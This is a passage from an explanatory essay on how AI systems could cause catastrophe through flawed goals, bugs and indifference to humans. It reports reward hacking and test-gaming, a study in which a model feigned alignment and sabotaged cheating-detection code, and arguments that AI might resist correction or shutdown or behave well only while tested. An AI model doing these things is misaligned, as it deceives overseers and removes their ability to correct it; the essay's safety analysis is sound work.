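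Yudkowsky illustrated Hibbard's proposal with a much cruder system than the one Hibbard had in mind. In his 2001 column, Hibbard also suggested using predictions of future happiness and measures of health and wealth, and he warned that a machine maximizing average happiness might be rewarded for the deaths of unhappy people. His confidence that machines could recognize human happiness looks more justified today than it did in 2006, since current AI models can easily explain why a smiley face isn't a happy person. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* also argues that the way people form values isn't very complex and resembles how current AI systems learn.

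Part of Yudkowsky's argument still holds, because a system can understand a concept without acting on it. It may accurately represent what its builders meant by happiness and yet pursue whatever its training rewarded. If the reward comes from people's reactions, a powerful enough system can earn it by changing the people, and better face recognition wouldn't prevent that.

### How a benign goal goes wrong

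Turchin and Denkenberger list several other errors that could turn a benevolent AI against the people it is supposed to help. The most familiar is taking commands literally. They think this could happen with almost any short set of commands, and suggest that legal systems are so large partly because laws need so much explanation. A short command also inevitably leaves out most of what people value. Arbital's *Complexity of value* cites the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things people value for their own sake. Many of them don't seem to have a simple definition that would separate the valuable forms from the worthless ones.

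Turchin and Denkenberger borrow an example from the novelist Stanisław Lem. People ask an AI that can only give advice how to stop population growth. It recommends a certain toothpaste and, separately, a treatment for baldness. Each is harmless alone, but together they activate two genes that are dangerous in combination. The AI was searching for a solution to the problem it was set, and exterminating people was not its goal. The story also shows that an AI can do this kind of damage without controlling machines, as long as people follow its advice.

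Another error comes from multiplying tiny probabilities by huge stakes. Suppose an AI sees a one-in-a-trillion chance of a future in which 10²⁴ people suffer terribly, and killing everyone now would prevent it. The expected number of victims is 10²⁴ × 10⁻¹², or a trillion. About 8 billion people are alive today, so on a simple count, doing nothing looks 125 times worse than killing them all. If the possible suffering were infinite, no probability above zero would be small enough to ignore. A person who reached this conclusion would suspect a mistake, but an AI that only maximizes expected value would act on it. One remedy is to cap how much any single outcome can count, but the AI would then treat any two disasters that exceed the cap as equally bad.

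The AI might also define "human" too narrowly or too broadly. If it counted only white men, it could neglect or harm everyone else. If it included extraterrestrials or computers, it might decide that humanity threatened future civilizations and should be eliminated. Hibbard's view that people agree almost unanimously about who is human holds for the people and objects they meet every day, but not for the unborn, who are also on Turchin and Denkenberger's list.

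One case on their list fits the category less well. An AI that came to believe in an afterlife might kill people to send them to paradise. Its goal, the good of humanity, could be exactly right, and the error would be in its beliefs about the world. Yudkowsky hoped early on that a system with the right goals would learn from factual mistakes like this, but the correction would come too late if the AI had already killed everyone.

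The subtlest errors arise when the AI tries to work out what people ought to want. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a Friendly AI should follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want if they were more intelligent and had more time to think. Such an AI wouldn't be stuck with its programmers' opinions, so it would avoid the mistake of a programmer who builds in a political system. Yudkowsky raised a related question in his dispute with Hibbard, wondering whether he would have labelled the training examples differently if he had known more or thought faster.

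People's wishes may not converge when an AI extrapolates them. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that the AI might settle on the values most widely shared across human cultures, which could be tribal values that include pleasure in killing and war. If it moved away from those values, it might find no common ground, or it might adopt the values of one group. They add that if it inferred what people value from the most popular television series of the time, it would build a world modelled on *Game of Thrones*. Less violent errors could still be disastrous. The AI might confine people to keep them from injury, or make them calmer and happier but take away love and creativity. It might replace them with digital copies that behave like people but feel nothing.

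Errors of extrapolation would be unusually hard to correct, because the AI could conclude that people who protested just hadn't thought about it enough, and sometimes that might be true. Giving living people a veto would guard against the worst mistakes but bring back the short-sightedness that extrapolation was meant to overcome, so the designers would have to choose between the two risks.

### Near misses

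Some of these errors would leave people alive in a world they hated. The researchers Brian Tomasik, Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor have argued that a goal that is almost right could cause more suffering than one that has nothing to do with people, so partly correcting a badly wrong goal could make the outcome worse. A paperclip maximizer has no lasting use for humans and would probably kill them. A nearly right goal would require people to exist, perhaps in enormous numbers. If it left out something essential about how they live, such as freedom from pain, the AI might keep billions of them in misery, and their number would grow with its power.

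One reply is that most small errors in an AI's goal wouldn't cause widespread suffering. That would require a goal that still values people's existence but no longer protects them from suffering. An AI with slightly wrong ideas about art or privacy would produce a flawed world, but not necessarily a terrible one. Friends' values also differ in small ways, and few people think a world shaped by a friend's values would be full of torment. This reply is persuasive about the average error but less reassuring about the worst ones, because one error in a complicated goal is enough if it affects the part that deals with pain.

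An unrelated goal could also lead to suffering. A paperclip maximizer might run huge numbers of simulations to plan its factories, and if the simulated minds could feel, their suffering might exceed that caused by any near miss. Nobody knows whether they would feel anything, so it is unclear which kind of failure would cause more suffering.

The argument also depends on how one compares suffering with extinction. Someone who thinks almost nothing is worse than human extinction may well prefer a near miss that includes some good lives. Turchin and Denkenberger exclude astronomical suffering from their definition of a catastrophe, so a near miss of this kind meets their definition only if it also ends civilization.

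If Tomasik, Sotala and Gloor are right, builders have reason to check most carefully the parts of a goal that deal with suffering, and to look for designs whose likely errors are harmless. Their argument doesn't justify careless goal design. It remains a thought experiment, and no existing system is powerful enough to test it.

### Reward hacking

In 2015, evidence on flawed goals was also mostly hypothetical. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* wrote that researchers couldn't test their solutions because AI algorithms weren't yet smart enough to show most of the difficulties expected of advanced agents. That has changed for reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task.

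In programming, for example, a developer wants working code and rewards the model when its code passes a set of tests. The tests are a proxy, and a model that finds a way to pass them without solving the problem gets the same reward as one that solves it. As with the printed smiles, the problem begins when the model becomes able to cheat.

Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks can begin to misbehave in other ways. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from the company's own training. One trick made a test program stop early with the signal that normally means success. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to feign agreement with its developers' aims and cooperate with malicious users,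 which the training hadn't rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

Both of Yudkowsky's failures appear in this experiment. The tests were a poor target, which is a small philosophical failure. The sabotage is closer to a technical failure, because the reward did not require it and the model generalized from cheating to something worse. The result resembles the emergent misalignment that followed fine-tuning on insecure code, but here the misalignment came from training on ordinary programming tasks with tests that the model could cheat.

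The researchers made cheating more likely by telling the model how to do it, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal training, but it is more informative about remedies. Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in that setting, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A stranger remedy, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, worked better. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Apparently the model had been learning something about what kind of system it was, and permission to cheat changed what it learned.

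Cheating also makes a model's abilities harder to measure. In June 2026, METR published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with cheating scored three ways. Suppose a hypothetical model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 succeed honestly, 20 succeed by cheating and 40 fail. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% (40 out of 80) if the evaluator excludes the attempts that involved cheating. None of these figures is simply correct. The lowest may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the tasks honestly, while the highest includes tasks it didn't actually do.

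AI systems can also help to repair such problems. In August 2026, automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures, which suggests that at least some known failures can be repaired without a human expert working through every step. But an automated researcher usually works toward a score too, so it might lower the measured rate of misbehaviour without removing the cause, much as the water system lowered recorded infections. People would have to check its repairs with tests it could not have seen.

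### Preventing goal errors

Builders can have the system learn its goal from people instead of writing it out in full. The usual method today is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its predictions serve as the system's reward. This is broadly Hibbard's 2001 proposal, with approval in place of happiness. It has the same weakness, because an answer that only looks good can receive as much reward as one that is good.

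Hibbard's 2012 note credits Daniel Dewey's paper *Learning What to Value* with describing the general problem. Dewey's approach treats people's reactions as evidence about the goal rather than as the goal itself. This matters once the system can manipulate people. A thermostat whose only goal is a high reading could hold a match to its thermometer. If its goal were a warm room, the match would be useless, because the reading would no longer indicate the room's temperature. Similarly, an AI trying to learn what is good for people would gain nothing by forcing them to smile. The builders would still have to tell it how to interpret the evidence, and they could get that wrong. Yudkowsky's point that many rules fit the same examples applies to this step too.

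Since some errors will get through, people need to be able to change the goal later. Yudkowsky's chapter describes a period when programmers are more capable than the AI and can edit its code without its consent. After that, he argued, a superhuman AI with the wrong goal might resist correction and would probably win. The smile maximizer has a reason to resist because it scores 300 smiles by printing and would score 100 if its programmers forced it back to medical care, so avoiding correction gains it 200 smiles. A correctable system therefore has to lose nothing by accepting a correction, and its design has to keep working as it becomes more capable. It also has to recognize who is allowed to correct it, or a thief could use the same mechanism to make it cause harm.

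Testing can catch errors earlier if the tests differ from the training conditions in the right way. The Army's researchers needed photos of tanks in sunshine, and the CoinRun agents needed levels with the coin in the middle. For the smile maximizer, the testers would have to offer a simulated printer and see whether the AI used it. That test is simple once somebody has thought of printing, but a system cleverer than its testers may find options that none of them thought to simulate. It might also recognize the simulation and behave well until the test ended.

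For that reason, some researchers wanted stronger guarantees than tests can give. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared the problem to autopilot software. Engineers who need guarantees about how such software behaves choose a very different architecture than they would if they only wanted an easy solution. He thought the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which no one would design if they had safety in mind from the start.

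## Bugs: faults in hardware and software

An AI system can harm people even if its builders chose the right goal. The city's water system did so when a faulty memory chip changed one district's minimum flow to 0.

Most bugs cause nothing worse than a crash or a wrong answer. A fault can cause a catastrophe only if nothing catches it before it affects something powerful. The nearest precedents come from nuclear weapons. Turchin and Denkenberger write that computer mistakes have been among the main causes of nuclear near misses, and that only quick human intervention prevented war. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Although the system wasn't intelligent, it was dangerous because its output fed into a response that people had planned in advance and had only minutes to reconsider.

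### Where faults come from

Turchin and Denkenberger list technical faults from the lowest level of the machine, its hardware, to the highest. A decaying atom, for example, might flip a bit in the description of an AI's goal, with a cascade of consequences. Yampolskiy imagines the extreme case, in which a single bit determines whether a system is friendly and a cosmic ray or a manufacturing defect flips it. He calls this highly unlikely but thinks designers should still address it. Current AI models have no such bit, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, but the software around a model may well have one, such as a setting that turns on a safety filter.

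An AI that improves itself by rewriting its own code can add new bugs with each version, and it may lose control of its surroundings while it restarts. Other bugs, left by the original programmers, stay dormant for years. Suppose the water system stores the number of times a pump has started in a memory field that holds numbers up to 65,535. At ten starts a day, the counter resets to zero after almost 18 years, and the system then treats a worn-out pump as new.

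Conflicts between the parts of a system are at the top of the list. Subgoals might compete for resources, or an AI might build and test a successor that resists when the first AI decides to delete it. Some of these cases are bugs only in a loose sense. If every part does what its designers specified, the fault is in the specification, which is closer to failed friendliness.

The same doubt applies to Turchin and Denkenberger's historical example, Eurisko, an early program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could revise its own rules. They write that a self-replicating rule killed it, and that another problem was a rule that hacked its internal measure of value. A rule that scores well without doing useful work is an early case of reward hacking, even if it looked like a malfunction to the programmer.

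### One flipped bit

The damage from a flipped bit depends on which bit flips. Computers often store a number in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. For ordinary values, the number is ±(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127). To store 1.0, the computer sets the exponent to 127, which is 01111111 in binary, and the sign and fraction to zero.

| Bit flipped in 1.0 | Result |
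| --- | --- |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 1.0000001 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.5 |
| Sign bit | −1.0 |
| Highest exponent bit | infinity |

The first error would be indistinguishable from ordinary rounding errors. Infinity tends to spread through a calculation and make the results so absurd that somebody notices. The flipped sign may be the worst of the four, because −1.0 is an ordinary number that could pass a check for extreme values while meaning the opposite of what it should.

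*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for flipped exponent bits in a 16-bit format that is common in AI training and also has eight exponent bits. The bits are numbered from 0 to 7, starting with the lowest. Flipping bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^j), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same amount. The rule holds as long as the result is finite. For the highest bit, the factor is 2¹²⁸, or about 3 followed by 38 zeros.

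This matters for gradients, the corrections that training applies to a model's parameters, because they are usually small. Small numbers have more zeros in their exponents, so a bit flip is more likely to inflate them. An inflated gradient does more harm than a shrunken one because it can distort the whole update instead of only losing its own contribution. Xia and colleagues therefore scale gradients up by a power of two, so that more of the vulnerable bits are already 1.

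They also tested which faults do lasting damage. In two small language models, they corrupted 100,000 numbers at 1% of the training steps, flipping four bits in each number. Faults in the calculations that decide which words the model attends to (the "query" and "key" calculations) barely changed performance at first, but left the greatest damage at the end of training. Faults in most other forward calculations caused larger jumps that faded. An engineer who watched only for sudden jumps would miss the more harmful faults. Normal hardware produces far fewer errors than this, so the experiment shows how errors spread but not how often they occur.

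### Silent errors in large training runs

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without any error signal. The best-known counts come from Meta's training of Llama 3, a language model released in 2024. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs), about one every three hours. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six of these (1.4%) to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. Google estimated a similar rate for its Gemini models, at one event every week or two.

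These counts leave out undetected errors, so the true number is probably higher. They are also old, although research papers from 2026 still rely on them. For larger clusters, *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* cites a projection that a job on 131,072 GPUs would fail about every 14 minutes. Scaling up the Llama 3 rate in proportion to the number of GPUs gives about 23 minutes, so the projection isn't outlandish. Heavy use can also bring out defects that factory tests miss, as *LLM-PRISM* explains. Engineers still know little about what the errors look like in the GPUs that AI companies use. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes an experiment done for that reason, which injected faults into a model of one such GPU over three million simulator-hours.

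An interruption to training is mostly a financial problem, because engineers can restart from a saved copy. Silent errors are harder to assess. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that silent errors can look like harmless noise but can also cause sudden jumps in error or lasting changes to the model's parameters. They limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters by recomputing the latest training step whenever an update looked suspicious.

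None of this is evidence that random corruption gives a model harmful aims. Xia and colleagues judged the damage by training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so they might have missed a change in its aims. But random damage to a complicated system is much more likely to make it worse at everything than good at something harmful.

### The sign error of 2019

A software bug at OpenAI made a language model good at the wrong thing. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early use of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers wanted GPT-2, with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. The reward came from people's choices among four continuations at a time.

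A model that pursued only this reward could drift into incoherent text that happened to score well. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the language of the original model:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

A reorganisation of the code reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually produce gibberish, because reversing the whole formula turns the penalty for strange language into a bonus. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals probably cancelled out for that term, so the model maximized −r − β log(π/ρ). It was trained to produce text with the lowest ratings while still avoiding strange language.

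Some invented numbers show the difference. Each of the last three columns gives the quantity that the model tries to maximize.

| Continuation | r | Penalty | Intended: r − penalty | Whole formula reversed: −r + penalty | Actual bug: −r − penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheerful and fluent | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Offensive and fluent | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 10 | −11 | 11 | −9 |

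The intended formula gives the highest score to the cheerful text, a full reversal to gibberish, and the actual bug to fluent, offensive text. The researchers had told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit material, so under the bug the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. Ziegler and colleagues call the result "maximally bad output".

The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggest a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which factory workers pull to stop the production line, so that anyone rating the texts could halt training. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) notes that ratings typically came back in about 30 minutes in runs that collected them during training. A cord could therefore have stopped such a run early.

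Most faults make a system useless, because useful behaviour requires many parts to work together and damage to any of them tends to spoil the result. But the sign error left GPT-2's skill with language intact and changed only what the skill was used for. It resembles the case of Yampolskiy's hacker, who reverses one sign in a system meant to cure cancer, except that the GPT-2 error was an accident.

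Nobody was harmed, but people dispute whether the same mistake could be catastrophic in a more powerful system. In an online discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, one contributor put the chance that such an AI kills everyone before people notice the fault at under one in a million. The contributor argued that a system trained from scratch on a reversed goal would most likely fail to learn at all. If it did learn, it would misbehave long before it was clever enough to deceive people, and they would switch it off. Another contributor thought that even one in a million was probably far too high for something so bad, and took the risk seriously because the bug had already happened once at a major AI company and extra care might reduce the risk only about tenfold.

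The first contributor's estimate is less reassuring than it sounds, because it applies to a system that starts training with no abilities. GPT-2 could already write fluently when its faulty training began, and developers now apply reinforcement learning to models that know far more. The contributor conceded that the bug would be more plausible in a system that learned its abilities before its goal, but doubted that anyone would build AI that way. Current practice falls between these two cases. Even so, anyone who had read a page of GPT-2's output during the faulty training would have seen that something was wrong, so early detection remains the best argument against a catastrophe of this kind.

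### Keeping a goal away from its opposite

The more detailed an AI's goal is about what people value, the worse the outcome if that goal is reversed. If the goal contains no accurate description of those values, reversing it won't produce the outcome people would hate most. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky therefore wants AI designs that are far from any outcome worse than quickly killing everyone, which he calls a hyperexistential risk. A system that maximizes V, a complete description of human values, is only one minus sign away from a system that maximizes −V.

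One apparent solution is for the designers to include a decoy in the AI's goal. They give it the goal U = V + W, where W makes one meaningless event, such as a certain string of characters appearing on a piece of paper, the worst possible outcome. If a cosmic ray then reverses U, the AI fills the universe with those pieces of paper, which would still kill everyone but without torturing anyone.

Yudkowsky thinks this wouldn't work. A working AI would want to prevent the terrible event and would realise that the event was likely only because W singled it out. It would then delete W from its successor's goal, which would remove the protection. The designers could instead pick a harmless event that would happen now and then anyway, so that deleting W wouldn't prevent it. They would also have to give W little enough weight that the AI didn't spend all its effort on the decoy.

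His preferred solution for early systems is to avoid giving them a complete description of human values. An AI with a limited task could avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved, without ranking the bad ones. If it learned from examples, people could label both death and fates worse than death "bad". The OpenAI case shows why this might help. Because raters gave explicit text very low marks, the reversed model learned to produce exactly what they liked least. If they had given every unwelcome continuation the same mark, the model would still have written unwelcome text, but its training would not have favored the worst kind.

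A drawback of this approach is that an AI may choose badly when every option is bad if it can't distinguish bad from worse. The approach also conflicts with the hope, discussed in the previous section, that AI might learn human values in full, and Yudkowsky accepts that early systems shouldn't try. It may be too late to apply this advice to language models, because the human writing they learn from describes in detail what people dread. Knowing what people dread isn't the same as having it in the goal, but it means a smaller fault could make a model pursue it.

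Yudkowsky doesn't think AI designs can be kept far from designs that would cause ordinary catastrophes, because anything powerful enough to save the world is close to something that could destroy it. He compares this to a calculator that correctly answers 34 when adding 17 and 17. A calculator that answers −34 would be almost identical, and engineers just try to prevent the error.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

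A bug can also appear long after training, in the software that delivers a model's answers to users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such bugs that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025.

The first bug began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. An affected user's follow-up questions were likely to go to the wrong servers too, so some people had a poor experience while others noticed nothing.

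The second bug occasionally made very unlikely words likely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. The third had been hidden by a workaround. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024 because Anthropic's servers sometimes dropped the most probable next word, a problem caused by parts of the calculation using different levels of precision. In August 2025 they removed it, believing they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. That fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were turned on.

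Anthropic normally tests changes on benchmarks and releases them to a small group first. Neither step caught these bugs, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which hid the faults from testers. Language models also give varying answers even when nothing is broken, so the bad answers users complained about looked like normal variation. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve real users.

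The episode is limited evidence about catastrophe because the faults only made the model's answers worse. But a careful company took weeks to find faults that users were already complaining about. A delay that long could matter a great deal if such a model were running a water supply.

### When a system people depend on stops

A fault that makes a system useless is harmless only if people can manage without that system. Turchin and Denkenberger consider what would happen if an AI that ran the world halted. Critical infrastructure would stop, and so would any protection against other AI systems. Nuclear plants, stores of spent fuel and dams become dangerous without intensive maintenance. Some machines might also keep running without supervision, including military drones, which could start a war.

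An AI could halt because of a hardware fault or a failed restart during an upgrade, or because it has finished its task. An AI stuck in an endless loop would look the same from outside. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem proved that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude from this that nobody can predict whether or when an AI will stop, which goes too far, because engineers can still prove whether many particular programs will stop, and they can design critical ones so that a proof is possible.

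Their "philosophical" halting is more speculative. An AI might conclude that its goals are arbitrary, or that the universe already contains infinite value, so nothing it did would change the total. It might find a contradiction in its goals or begin to doubt that it exists. It might also be unable to prove important facts about its own future versions, because there are mathematical limits on what a formal system can prove about itself.

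These scenarios assume an AI that lets an abstract argument override everything else it does. People who find such arguments convincing still carry on with their daily lives, and current chatbots can discuss whether any goal is justified and then answer the next question. A system that followed a formal rule for maximizing value might be more vulnerable, because infinite totals break simple versions of such rules. But no known AI system has stopped in this way, so ordinary technical failure is a better reason to prepare for a halt.

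The best preparation for a halt is a manual fallback that people practise and can sustain for longer than a repair takes. If a city can run its pumps by hand for three days, a two-day halt is a nuisance, but it is an emergency if the staff who knew how to operate the valves retired ten years ago. Much of the danger of a halt therefore depends on decisions about staff and equipment that are unrelated to how the AI works.

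### Catching faults, and whether AI could repair itself

Engineers have better tools against random hardware faults than against any other cause in this classification. Error-correcting memory can repair a single flipped bit. A system can also keep three copies of an important value and use the one that the majority agree on. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is about three in a trillion, so the single-bit error Yampolskiy describes is no longer a serious worry.

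The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. Three copies of the same program have the same coding error, so they will all give the same wrong answer. Xia and colleagues run the vulnerable query and key calculations twice and compare compact fingerprints of the results. Together with their other protections, this added between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time of two models with about a billion parameters or fewer. Repeating a calculation can detect temporary faults, but a permanently defective chip could make the same mistake both times, so running the repeat on a second chip would be a better check. Detecting a coding error would require a second version with different code, preferably written by different people.

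Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, can rule out some coding errors. It would have been a good defence against the reversed sign if the specification had contained the correct one. It is much harder to apply to a trained model, because nobody can write down precisely what the model should do in every situation. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that testing is also limited, because the number of possible internal states grows explosively with a system's size. For example, 300 on/off switches have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

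Bugs may matter less as AI improves, since a very capable system could find and repair its own. Turchin and Denkenberger hope that a superhuman AI would design a "safe mode" for recovering from most bugs, and Yudkowsky expected in 2001 that mistakes would become rarer as a system grew more intelligent. This is plausible for faults that leave the AI's goal intact. An AI whose goal is to keep the water running would have good reason to repair a corrupted minimum-flow setting.

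But self-repair may never catch up with the bugs that self-improvement introduces. If each new version of an AI removes 90% of the existing bugs and adds ten, the number settles at about 11. Turchin and Denkenberger add that an AI racing against rivals would probably accept riskier changes. They also suggest that a decentralised design, like that of the internet, would survive faults better, though at a greater risk of conflict between its parts.

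Self-repair is least reliable when the fault is in the goal. A system whose goal has changed sign would judge any proposed repair by the reversed goal, so it would treat restoring the original goal as damage. It might also fix its other bugs and become more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. The check on the goal therefore has to come from outside the system, from a copy of the original goal that it can't alter and from people who can stop it.

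## Indifference: goals in which humans do not count

An indifferent AI has a goal that doesn't concern people at all. The factory's AI in the water example is indifferent, and it would drain an uninhabited lake in the same way. An AI with a reversed goal, by contrast, still responds to what people value, because it works to bring about the opposite.

The argument that indifference could end in catastrophe has three steps. First, the AI's goal gives no weight to people, so harming them does not in itself count as a loss to the AI. Second, land, energy, raw materials and computing power help with almost any goal, so the AI has a reason to acquire them. Third, people use those resources and may try to stop the AI, so it has two reasons to act against them. The argument also depends on the AI being powerful enough to succeed.

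Indifference does not involve hostility. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that describing AI in terms of desire or resentment makes the danger seem to depend on a machine coming to hate people. They prefer to ask what objective a system pursues, what actions it can take, and whether people can still intervene.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals vary independently, so a very intelligent machine could have a goal with no place for people. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, explains that on this view a superintelligence could want nothing more than to make paperclips or dance the Macarena. The thesis establishes only that such a mind is possible. How likely people are to build one depends on how they train their systems.

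### Paperclips and atoms

The best-known indifferent AI is the paperclip maximizer. Its paperclips stand for anything that people wouldn't want in unlimited quantities. In popular versions of the story, a factory owner asks for paperclips and the AI carries out the order too thoroughly, which would be failed friendliness. Yudkowsky has said that he originally had a different mistake in mind, in which the builders aim for some other goal and the AI comes to value tiny shapes that happen to look like paperclips. More careful wording of the order couldn't have prevented this disaster, because nobody asked for paperclips.

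Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter also says that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Gallow calls this Yudkowsky's aphorism. It follows a description of an AI that could use molecular nanotechnology to rearrange all the matter in the solar system. To such an AI, people would be raw material, just as rocks would. The remark doesn't apply to every system with a strange goal, since most would have no use for atoms they couldn't rearrange.

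Turchin and Denkenberger list the use of human atoms as material among the risks from an AI that has escaped onto the internet but hasn't yet taken over the Earth. That seems early, because an AI still in hiding would have few means of turning people into anything useful and would lose a great deal if anyone noticed.

### What an objective leaves out

Builders usually include some of the things people care about in a goal and omit others; they rarely leave people out completely. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare such goals to contracts, which rarely cover all situations because listing them would be impossible or too expensive. The parties to a contract can renegotiate it later or let a third party, such as a judge, fill the gaps, but an AI that simply maximizes its written objective does neither.

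*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI that maximizes a proxy for what people want. The proxy rises with some of the goods people care about and ignores the rest. More of any good is always better for people, but the goods compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum below which it can't fall. If the AI settles into a final state, every omitted good ends up at its minimum.

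The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an omitted good were still above its minimum in the final state. The AI could then take a little of it, use the freed resources to produce more of a good that counts, and raise its score, so that state couldn't have been final.

Suppose 100 units of resources are divided among food, transport, clean air and quiet, and each good is worth the square root of the units it gets. The AI's proxy covers only food and transport.

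| Units for food, transport, air, quiet | Proxy | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 10 | 20 |
| 49, 49, 1, 1 | 14.0 | 16 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

An operator who watched only the proxy would see a 41% improvement, while people lost 29% of what they valued. Leaving one unit each for air and quiet would lower the AI's score by only about 1%, but it takes those units anyway.

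People don't always end up worse off. If all 100 units had started in clean air, the true value would have been 10, and the AI would have raised it to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need stronger conditions to guarantee harm. Loosely, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted good must be able to fall very far. The loss can then exceed any given limit if that good's minimum is low enough.

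With square roots, the loss is limited, because a good with no units is worth zero. A logarithm better fits something people can't live without, such as breathable air. Suppose each good is worth the natural logarithm of its units. If the AI leaves one unit each for air and quiet, its score and the true value are both 7.78. If it leaves a millionth of a unit each, its score rises to 7.82 and the true value falls to about −20. The AI gains almost nothing by taking the last of the air, but a maximizer will act on any gain, however small.

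The result assumes that the AI keeps going until it can't raise its score any further. Real systems usually stop earlier, which can be good for people. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also modelled a content recommendation service whose objective included advertising revenue and engagement quality but left out diversity and community well-being. Total value rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly, so a short trial would have made the system look successful.

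### Instrumental convergence

In the model of omitted goods, the AI controls the shared resources from the start. Instrumental convergence is the claim that an AI would try to get that control, whatever its final goal. Omohundro's 2008 argument, described earlier, covers survival, resources and stable goals. Turchin and Denkenberger recount in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that Bostrom's later list of five also includes greater intelligence and better technology. A machine that calculates digits of π would benefit from all five, since it will find more digits if it survives, keeps the same goal and has more processors.

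Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom's 2012 statement of the thesis combines. The first is that things like resources would help with a wide range of goals, and the second is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The second doesn't follow from the first, because pursuing one thing can mean giving up something else. In Gallow's example, a billion dollars would help a person achieve almost anything, but most people don't try to become billionaires because they would rather spend their time on other things. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, for instance whether raising the chance of success is enough.

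Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of the idea into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They modelled the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward.

A small example shows how the theorem works. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leaves it in one state forever, or stay on and settle in any of three other states. It cares only about the reward in the state where it ends up. If we assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in six of the 24 orders. In the other 18, the best policy is to stay on. The agent gets no reward for survival itself. Staying on is usually best because it gives the agent three possible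 end states, while shutdown gives it one.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to earn future reward:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent can earn from state s onward, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

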